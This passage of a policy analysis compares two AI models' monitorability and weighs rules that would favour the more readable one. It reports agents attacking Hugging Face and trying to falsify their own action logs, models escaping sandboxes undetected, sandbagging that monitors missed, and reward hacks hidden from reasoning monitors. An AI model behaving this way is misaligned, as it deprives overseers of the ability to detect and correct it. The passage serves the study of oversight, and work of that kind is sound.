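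Greenblatt, who worked on the investigation, said that the team relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought and still found it difficult to understand so many agents. Alex Mallen, another safety researcher, doubted that the investigators could have uncovered half of what they did without the chains of thought. According to Greenblatt, the agents had also been very interested in tampering with the records of their own work. A log of actions is poor evidence if an agent can falsify it, and an agent able to plan at length without writing its reasoning down could have built a false account much harder to expose.

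The incident shows both the value and the limits of readable reasoning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came before Astra, and their reasoning was readable enough for investigators to reconstruct the attack. That helps with future incidents, but nobody read the reasoning in time to stop this one. OpenAI extended monitoring to all tool use by its newest models, including in evaluations and training runs, only after the attack.

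The model's reasoning about the attack did help OpenAI test the next model. OpenAI built the planted-target test in response to the attack, and a few months earlier it would not have thought to look for the result, Astra's 0%. A comparison of Sol and Astra that counted only the failures a monitor stops would leave out this benefit. The benefit is hard to measure, but a developer loses some of it with every model whose reasoning explains less.

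### Evidence from other developers

Astra is one company's model, so it could be an exception, but AISI had predicted a general decline before Astra was released. *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues published in May 2026, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, universities and non-profit groups. It examines five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal activations, the way it stores memories, and training that encourages it to be honest. Its main conclusion is that current oversight depends on properties that are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. It recommends that developers track and report changes in those properties, and invest in newer methods as a fallback.

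Expert opinion is weak evidence about how fast something will happen. The experts may have been too optimistic here, because some of these properties weakened quickly in the tests that Taylor and colleagues published in December.

One of the December experiments bears on monitors that see only actions. Researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, reached 32%.

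The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused the task, so Mythos escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps, which fits the idea that elaborate misbehaviour is harder to hide.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's, but AISI found that a monitor limited to actions missed more with newer models. Operators therefore can't assume that actions will be a safe fallback when reasoning becomes less informative, because both kinds of evidence may weaken at the same time.

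AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Newer models were better at this but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute reported no figures on how often models do such things in ordinary use without being told to.

In a review published in October 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, based on examples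 the company had kept out of the public version.

This is close to the argument for a trusted model, which is safe because of what it can't do. It gives a developer in Anthropic's position a reason to prefer its weaker models for sensitive work, even if their reasoning were no easier to read. It also means that some of this reassurance is lost with each more capable model, so the developer has to rely more on monitoring just as monitoring is getting harder.

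### Would a rule favouring Sol have reduced risk?

Suppose that in September 2026 a rule had required companies to keep using Sol for agents with access to important systems. Whether this would have reduced harm depends on how many severe actions each model takes, how many of those actions the monitor misses, and how much useful work Astra adds.

In OpenAI's simulation, the monitor flagged 73 of Sol's actions and 34 of Astra's as severe in 54,218 tasks. If every flag was correct and the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe actions, Sol took about 81 such actions and the monitor missed 8. Nobody knows the monitor's recall for Astra, so the table shows results for four possible values.

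| Recall assumed for Astra | Astra's severe actions | Missed by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 38 | 4 |
| 75% | 45 | 11 |
| 60% | 57 | 23 |
| 40% | 85 | 51 |

If the monitor's recall is the same for both models, Astra is better on every count, and a rule favouring Sol would have increased the harm and wasted Astra's extra ability. If recall for Astra is between about 42% and 81%, Astra still takes fewer severe actions than Sol, but the monitor misses more of Astra's. Below about 42%, Astra takes more severe actions than Sol, even though the monitor flags fewer of Astra's.

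At 60%, using Sol would avoid about 2.7 missed actions per 10,000 tasks. If Astra's work were worth a dollar more per task, the rule's benefit would exceed the value lost when a missed action did more than about $3,700 of damage. If Astra's work were worth ten dollars more, that threshold would be about $37,000. Using Sol gives up little value on work like the DeepSWE tasks, where the models are nearly equal, and much more on command-line work, where Astra is far ahead.

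For agents that might delete data or attack another system, the top row is probably the most accurate. Such actions are visible, and monitors that saw both reasoning and actions caught nearly all of them in OpenAI's tests, even when Astra was trying to hide them. Sol was also much more likely to overstep, so a general rule favouring Sol would probably have made this kind of harm more common.

The case for Sol is stronger when the main fear is sandbagging, or deliberately poor work, for example when a model helps test whether another system is dangerous. The monitor then matters as much as the model. OpenAI's production monitor missed nearly all the sandbagging by either model on the dangerous-knowledge questions, so Sol would have offered little protection with it. Sol was far easier to catch with a monitor built to look for sandbagging in the reasoning. A rule that required Sol without specifying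 the monitor could have made a company give up Astra's better work for no benefit.

These judgements rest on tests in which researchers told the models to misbehave, and there is no figure for the monitor's recall on misbehaviour that nobody asked for. Flags alone can't provide one, because the monitor doesn't flag the actions it misses. OpenAI could have people check a random sample of the tasks that the monitor passed, but this would be slow because severe actions are so rare. Even if the monitor caught only 60% of Astra's severe actions, a reviewer would have to read about 2,400 unflagged tasks, on average, to find one that it had missed, and would have to recognise the action when they read it. Estimating the rate well enough to compare two models would require reading many times more tasks.

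A comparison would also need to run both models at the reasoning effort customers use, with the same production monitor, and count the monitor's false alarms. To detect sandbagging, it would need an independent estimate of how well each model can do the work, since a model's reasoning and actions may both fail to show that it held back.

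## Rules that exist and rules that have been proposed

OpenAI decided for itself how much monitorability it could give up in return for Astra's other improvements. Several companies have made promises that affect such decisions, and a few laws require developers to disclose some of the evidence. None of these promises or laws specifies how monitorable a model must be before its developer may release it.

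### What companies have promised

OpenAI's promise in the GPT-6 Astra system card comes closest to a rule favouring more monitorable systems. The company said it would not accept further degradation of its monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models' alignment carries over to new situations. It has not defined the limit. In November it released GPT-6.2, which was better than Astra at evading monitors in some tests, and outsiders could not tell whether this had brought the company closer to the limit.

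Pachocki also pledged that OpenAI would hold back further scaling "as needed", whatever its rivals did, but he gave no criterion for when that would be. OpenAI has an older, more specific rule about training, which is that it tries not to supervise a model's reasoning. According to Pachocki, this was the main reason OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, an early reasoning model. OpenAI also requires Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them, though it designs and grades that evaluation itself.

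Anthropic and Google DeepMind have offered access to information more than they have offered limits on what they build. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic would "generally seek" to tell outside evaluators about a model's architecture if this was highly relevant to a risk assessment, and that Google DeepMind may let them read raw reasoning for a specific purpose, but either company can decline. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, noticed that Anthropic's public roadmap of high-priority safety goals included none for alignment. In an essay for Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that people must strive to keep AI reasoning visible, but their essay does not commit the company.

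Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct for its own models (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above both capability and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans a revised version for 2027. These provisions give up some performance for control, but they govern what a model does, and Microsoft could enforce them only if its monitors could detect when a model had broken them.

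The industry's shared position is a preference, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that other considerations can override its advice. The Forum suggests that a developer might turn down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. Astra was a harder case because it offered a large gain on some tasks and better behaviour in many tests.

### What the law requires

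Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers evaluate monitorability and file the results with the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The code is voluntary, though developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Officials can use a filing to compare a model with its predecessor, but the filing does not set a standard the model must meet.

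California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Just Security, an American law and policy journal, notes that neither law lets regulators halt a deployment or require substantive mitigations.

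SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, and most of OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from such tests. A developer also cannot report evasion it does not notice, so a model that is harder to monitor may lead to fewer reports.

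The law also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If OpenAI's framework set a numerical limit on lost monitorability, California could penalise the company for exceeding it. The risk of a penalty gives companies that might exceed such a limit a reason to keep their wording vague.

LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. A developer could report a similar attack on time without having kept the text that would explain it.

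An Illinois law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The White House intervened in 2026 over the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no concrete thresholds for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the White House's request.

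### A duty to measure and report

Proposals for stronger rules follow five main designs, and Astra is a useful test for each because it was more capable but less monitorable than Sol. The least demanding design requires developers to measure monitorability and publish the results. Korbak and colleagues asked for this in 2025, and also wanted developers to explain each test's methods and limitations. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and elsewhere, but they wrote as individuals, so the paper doesn't bind those companies.

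Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose five things:

- the raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders
- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithful it is
- what share of harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- how much the monitor gains from reading the reasoning

They chose these from 21 candidates, scoring each on qualities such as how informative it would be and whether outsiders could verify it. No company reports all five, but each has been reported by at least one. The first matters most, because outsiders cannot check the other four without the text.

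Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) focuses on opaque serial depth, the longest run of dependent steps a model can carry out without writing anything readable. A company would report its model's depth as a multiple of a published model's. Outside evaluators could verify the figure without seeing the design, by interviewing staff and giving them a way to report false claims. Such a check could have settled whether Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Dean Ball of OpenAI compared the argument over Astra to people disputing a listed company's finances online without audited accounts.

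Redwood also proposes a measurement that would help with the dispute over why Astra became harder to monitor. Suppose that past models gained four points in what they could do without writing out their reasoning for every ten points they gained in overall ability. A new model that gains ten points overall and four without writing fits that trend, so its greater capability would explain the increase. If it instead gains nine without writing, capability alone would not explain the increase, and evaluators should look for a cause in its training or architecture.

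To enforce a reporting duty, a regulator needs the power to punish false or missing reports, and auditors with enough access to spot them. A developer could still choose flattering tests, or test a better monitor than the one it runs in practice. Davies and Bearman would make companies disclose any material difference between the tested monitor and the one in use. Reports also can't cover properties that nobody has thought to measure. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist.

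OpenAI would easily have met a reporting duty for Astra. It described the decline in detail, faced questions from US senator Chris Van Hollen, and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. Still, because OpenAI published the results, a customer worried about sandbagging could read them and stay with Sol.

### A minimum score

A regulator or a company's own policy could block a model that falls below a minimum score. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion, describes one version of this rule ("neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in internal states instead of words). A company would use a model internally only if the model cannot carry out difficult sabotage without a monitor noticing. In each test, the model gets an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and testers do their best to help it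 succeed at both. The monitor is about as capable as the model and can use any technique the company uses in practice, including methods that examine the model's internals.

A company that failed to meet the rule could undo whatever had made the model harder to monitor, or build a better monitor. Unlike a ban on particular training methods, the rule would also catch a model that had become harder to monitor simply by becoming more capable.

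Testers would have to decide how much pressure to put on the model to evade the monitor. If they only tell the model to avoid detection, they may underestimate what it could do. If they train it against the monitor for long enough, any model might learn to evade it, and the rule would block every model. The proposal calls for about as much pressure as the model might realistically have met in training. Redwood suggests testing at several levels, including some fine-tuning, in case the model deliberately does badly when it is only asked to evade the monitor.

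One reply in the discussion predicts that companies would fight over the results after every training run, when staff had already worked hard on the model and wanted to release it. Retraining is so expensive that a company would probably do a little fine-tuning to improve the score and declare the problem fixed. The reply also points out that such tests cover only the kinds of sabotage people already know to look for, while ordinary reasoning can reveal kinds nobody expected.

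If a regulator had required 80% recall in September 2026, Astra would have failed on covert sandbagging, even with a monitor built to detect it, but passed on the hacking exercises with a monitor that had access to both reasoning and actions. If the regulator had also required OpenAI's production monitor, Sol would have failed the sandbagging test too, and the rule would have banned the model it was supposed to favour.

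A regulator could instead forbid any new model from being less monitorable than its predecessor, but the predecessor may be a poor standard. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after allowing for length. Argon would therefore pass, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most control of any model.

A good score also doesn't help if nobody runs the monitor. OpenAI has said that its monitoring system would probably have caught the Hugging Face attack if it had been running at the time. A rule that sets a minimum score therefore also needs to require the developer to use the monitor it tested.

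### A ban on named architectures

The argument for banning an architecture is that evidence against it may arrive too late. Suppose ordinary models can at first do tasks of up to four minutes without writing anything down, and that this limit doubles every 12 months. With a new architecture, the limit starts at the same point but doubles every eight months. After four months the limits are 5.0 and 5.7 minutes, a difference that a test could easily miss. After three years they are 32 and about 91 minutes, and by then the developer may have built its whole business on the new architecture.

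In the neuralese discussion, supporters of a ban want to settle the matter before companies invest heavily. One adds that an architecture with unlimited serial depth, unlike poor monitorability, has a precise mathematical definition. The person who proposed the sabotage test disagrees about the politics and thinks it is easier to get a method withdrawn once there is clear evidence of harm.

Astra shows that the effect of a ban depends on which feature it restricts. If the press reports were right, a ban on recurrent depth would have blocked Astra, although Pachocki's figure suggests that recurrence had little to do with its lower monitorability. A ban on models more than three times as deep as GPT-4 would have allowed Astra despite its lower monitorability. That limit is still useful against a much deeper successor, but it would not have prevented the decline in monitorability seen in Astra.

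A developer could get round a ban on recurrence by stacking more ordinary layers, so the rule should limit depth rather than name a technique. The developer could also let agents share internal states instead of text, which Redwood warns might add very little depth while allowing communication that nobody can read. To enforce the rule, someone outside the company would have to learn about its designs, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argues that making such methods public helps them spread. Confidential checks would reduce that risk, though Anthropic regards even limited sharing as a serious source of leaks.

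A related rule would ban training on the model's written reasoning. Cheng quotes a small experiment from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. When training put pressure on the model's thoughts, the share of reward hacks (exploits of flaws in the scoring) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where training had no access to the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure itself does harm, although the run was not part of training any production model.

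OpenAI and Anthropic have both trained on reasoning by accident, so a regulator would have to inspect training systems to enforce a ban on the practice. The ban would also need a way to grant exceptions when supervising the reasoning makes a model safer.

### Stricter rules for high-stakes uses

Under the fourth design, the required monitorability depends on what the system does. For example, a hospital might be free to use any model to draft letters, but need a monitor with tested recall before letting an agent change prescriptions. American law already does something similar. It regulates medical software more lightly if doctors can review its advice, and it requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit.

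Regulators of hospitals, banks and power companies could enforce such a rule through the inspections they already carry out. They understand the harm a failure would do, but few could test a frontier model themselves, so they would depend on figures from its developer. The rule therefore works best if developers are also required to report those figures.

A company might avoid the stricter rules by describing a risky use as a harmless one. For example, a hospital could say that its agent only recommends prescriptions, even though a doctor approves two hundred of them an hour with one click each. An agent's permissions to delete, pay for or publish things are harder to disguise because the system records them. A rule that applied to permissions would also cover an agent that started out handling letters and later gained access to patient records.

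Customers could have used Astra for most work under this design, but the regulator would have had to choose the right model for the rest. A rule that required the more monitorable model for every high-stakes use would have suited safety tests of other AI systems, where sandbagging is the main fear. It would not have suited agents that could damage servers, because Astra was probably safer in that role.

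Operators could comply by raising a model's reasoning effort or by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. But a developer's own research would probably fall outside these rules, because no sector regulator supervises it. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested in one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

### Making the developer prove safety in another way

A fifth design, based on OpenAI's promise, would let monitorability fall only if the developer has other evidence that the model is safe. OpenAI now judges that evidence itself, but a rule would require it to convince someone else. Pachocki supports a change of this kind and wants company safety policies to develop into mandatory standards for further development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

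Redwood proposes that each company publish in advance which test results it would accept as proof that a deeper architecture does not reduce monitorability. This would make it harder for the company to run many tests and report only the favourable ones. The company would also have to explain how it weighs performance against monitorability when it designs new models.

The examiner would need to reject evidence that depends on the reasoning in question, such as OpenAI's count of severe flags in simulated coding work. The planted-target test is better evidence, though Astra may have behaved well there because it suspected it was being tested.

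A careful examiner would probably have accepted that Astra was less likely to overstep in visible ways, but not that OpenAI could catch it sandbagging. The examiner could then have approved the release but barred Astra from safety research until OpenAI had a working monitor. Of the five designs, this one treats Astra most sensibly, but it also requires the most from the regulator, who needs the expertise to judge new kinds of evidence and the power to refuse approval. The California and New York laws do not yet give regulators that power, and an examiner short of staff might approve whatever a company submitted.

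### A shared standard, and rivals who might ignore it

A company that adopts any of these rules alone may lose business to one that does not. After Astra's release, several people inside and outside OpenAI called for a common standard. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, wanted several laboratories to commit to avoiding neuralese. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to help set up an industry-wide standard, which he said would require careful technical specifications as well as political will.

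The companies do not yet have a common test to put into such a standard, so a practical first step would be to agree on one small set of tests, even before agreeing on a pass mark. The sabotage-test proposal would begin with a joint statement that companies should not use models that fail, or with a request for legislation, because a formal agreement to limit products might raise competition-law problems.

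Critics object that some rivals will refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments build ways to verify compliance now, in case voluntary promises fail. Compliance would be easiest to check for open-weight models, which include most of the leading Chinese ones, because anyone can work out a published model's depth. A foreign company that kept its model secret would be much harder to check without an international agreement. Davies and Bearman limit their argument about coordination to American developers.

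Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, gives a reason to expect some restraint even without enforcement. He thinks nobody wants a very capable model whose alignment they do not understand and which can reliably do severe harm unnoticed. That should deter a company from using such a model for its own most sensitive work. The deterrent is weaker when customers or the public would suffer most of the damage.

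### Whether readable reasoning should be a principle

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) take a firmer line than any of these proposals, arguing that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. They wrote after a series of incidents that went well beyond Hugging Face. OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic agents had sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini had broken out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

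Taken literally, their principle would have blocked Astra whatever other evidence OpenAI offered, leaving customers with Sol, which attacked the planted target in about half of its test runs. The principle is easier to defend as a rule about investigations. After an incident, someone has to establish what the agents did and why, and a developer should not escape responsibility because its own design made that impossible.

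Others object to basing any rule on written reasoning. Achiam thinks it was always too fragile to be an acceptable backstop for long-term safety. He considers it worth protecting, but opposes making readable reasoning a principle because he thinks strategies that depend on it will eventually fail.

Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that the fact that something useful will break one day is no reason to break it early, especially with no replacement. When Achiam answered that the technique's basis was unsound, Shavit pointed to research measuring how far people can rely on it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called chain-of-thought monitoring the best current tool for safety and said its loss would be a major tragedy. He was not very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective depth, but feared that developers would keep adding depth.

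Achiam's prediction may well be right, given how much monitorability fell from Sol to Astra, but it is an argument against permanent rules. A regulator could instead write a temporary requirement that expires after a year unless new tests show that reasoning still helps monitors catch misbehaviour. Shavit's reply is also limited, because research can show how reliable the technique was for the last model, but a company still has to repeat the work for the next one.

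Some people expect methods that examine a model's internals to replace written reasoning as a way to monitor it. The OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" predicted in September that such methods would be at least as good within a year. Ryan Greenblatt doubted it, and added that these methods might overtake written reasoning only because written reasoning had lost nearly all its value. Pachocki hopes to combine the two by training monitors with direct access to a model's internals.

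A rule can set the required recall and let the developer choose the method, as the sabotage-test proposal does, without guessing who is right. The choice would still affect who can check the result. A judge or a journalist can read a sentence in which an agent plans to delete a log, but would have to trust an expert, or another AI system, to interpret a pattern of internal numbers.

### What a weaker model could cost

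Requiring a more monitorable system can also do harm. If a rule replaced the opaque AI system in the Swedish mammography trial with a readable one that was no better than unaided radiologists, screening would detect about 1.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 women.

Using a weaker model could also leave people less able to defend themselves against dangerous AI. Pachocki thinks there is only a short time to use the best available models to secure critical systems against cyberattacks. Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so defenders who had to use Sol might leave some of those flaws unfixed.

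The same ability also makes a missed failure more dangerous, and Pachocki warns against using the need for defence to excuse recklessness. A rule could allow the stronger model for work that people can check afterwards. If Astra reports a flaw, an engineer can reproduce it and test the repair without trusting Astra's reasoning. Nobody can check a flaw that Astra found but withheld, so a careful operator would run a second model on the same code. Neither precaution requires giving Astra control of the live system.

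### When a score becomes a target

When money depends on a score, developers have a reason to improve the score instead of the thing it measures. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for planning to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A company under pressure to pass a monitorability test might train its next model on similar tests, and get reasoning that looks open in the test but hides more elsewhere.

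Davies and Bearman leave the tests unnamed. That works for a reporting duty, but a company facing a fine could fairly complain that it did not know what it had to pass. Driving examiners deal with the same problem by publishing the skills they test and keeping the route secret. A regulator could publish the kinds of misbehaviour that must be detected and the recall it requires, then have independent evaluators write new cases for each test.

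Redwood suggests that evaluators could also use misbehaviour from real deployments. They would check whether the model had written down its decision to misbehave and how obvious this was to a weaker monitor. No developer could have trained on those cases in advance, and the model would have had less reason to suspect a test. But the sample would include only misbehaviour that someone had noticed, so it would make monitoring look better than it is unless evaluators also searched work that nobody had flagged.
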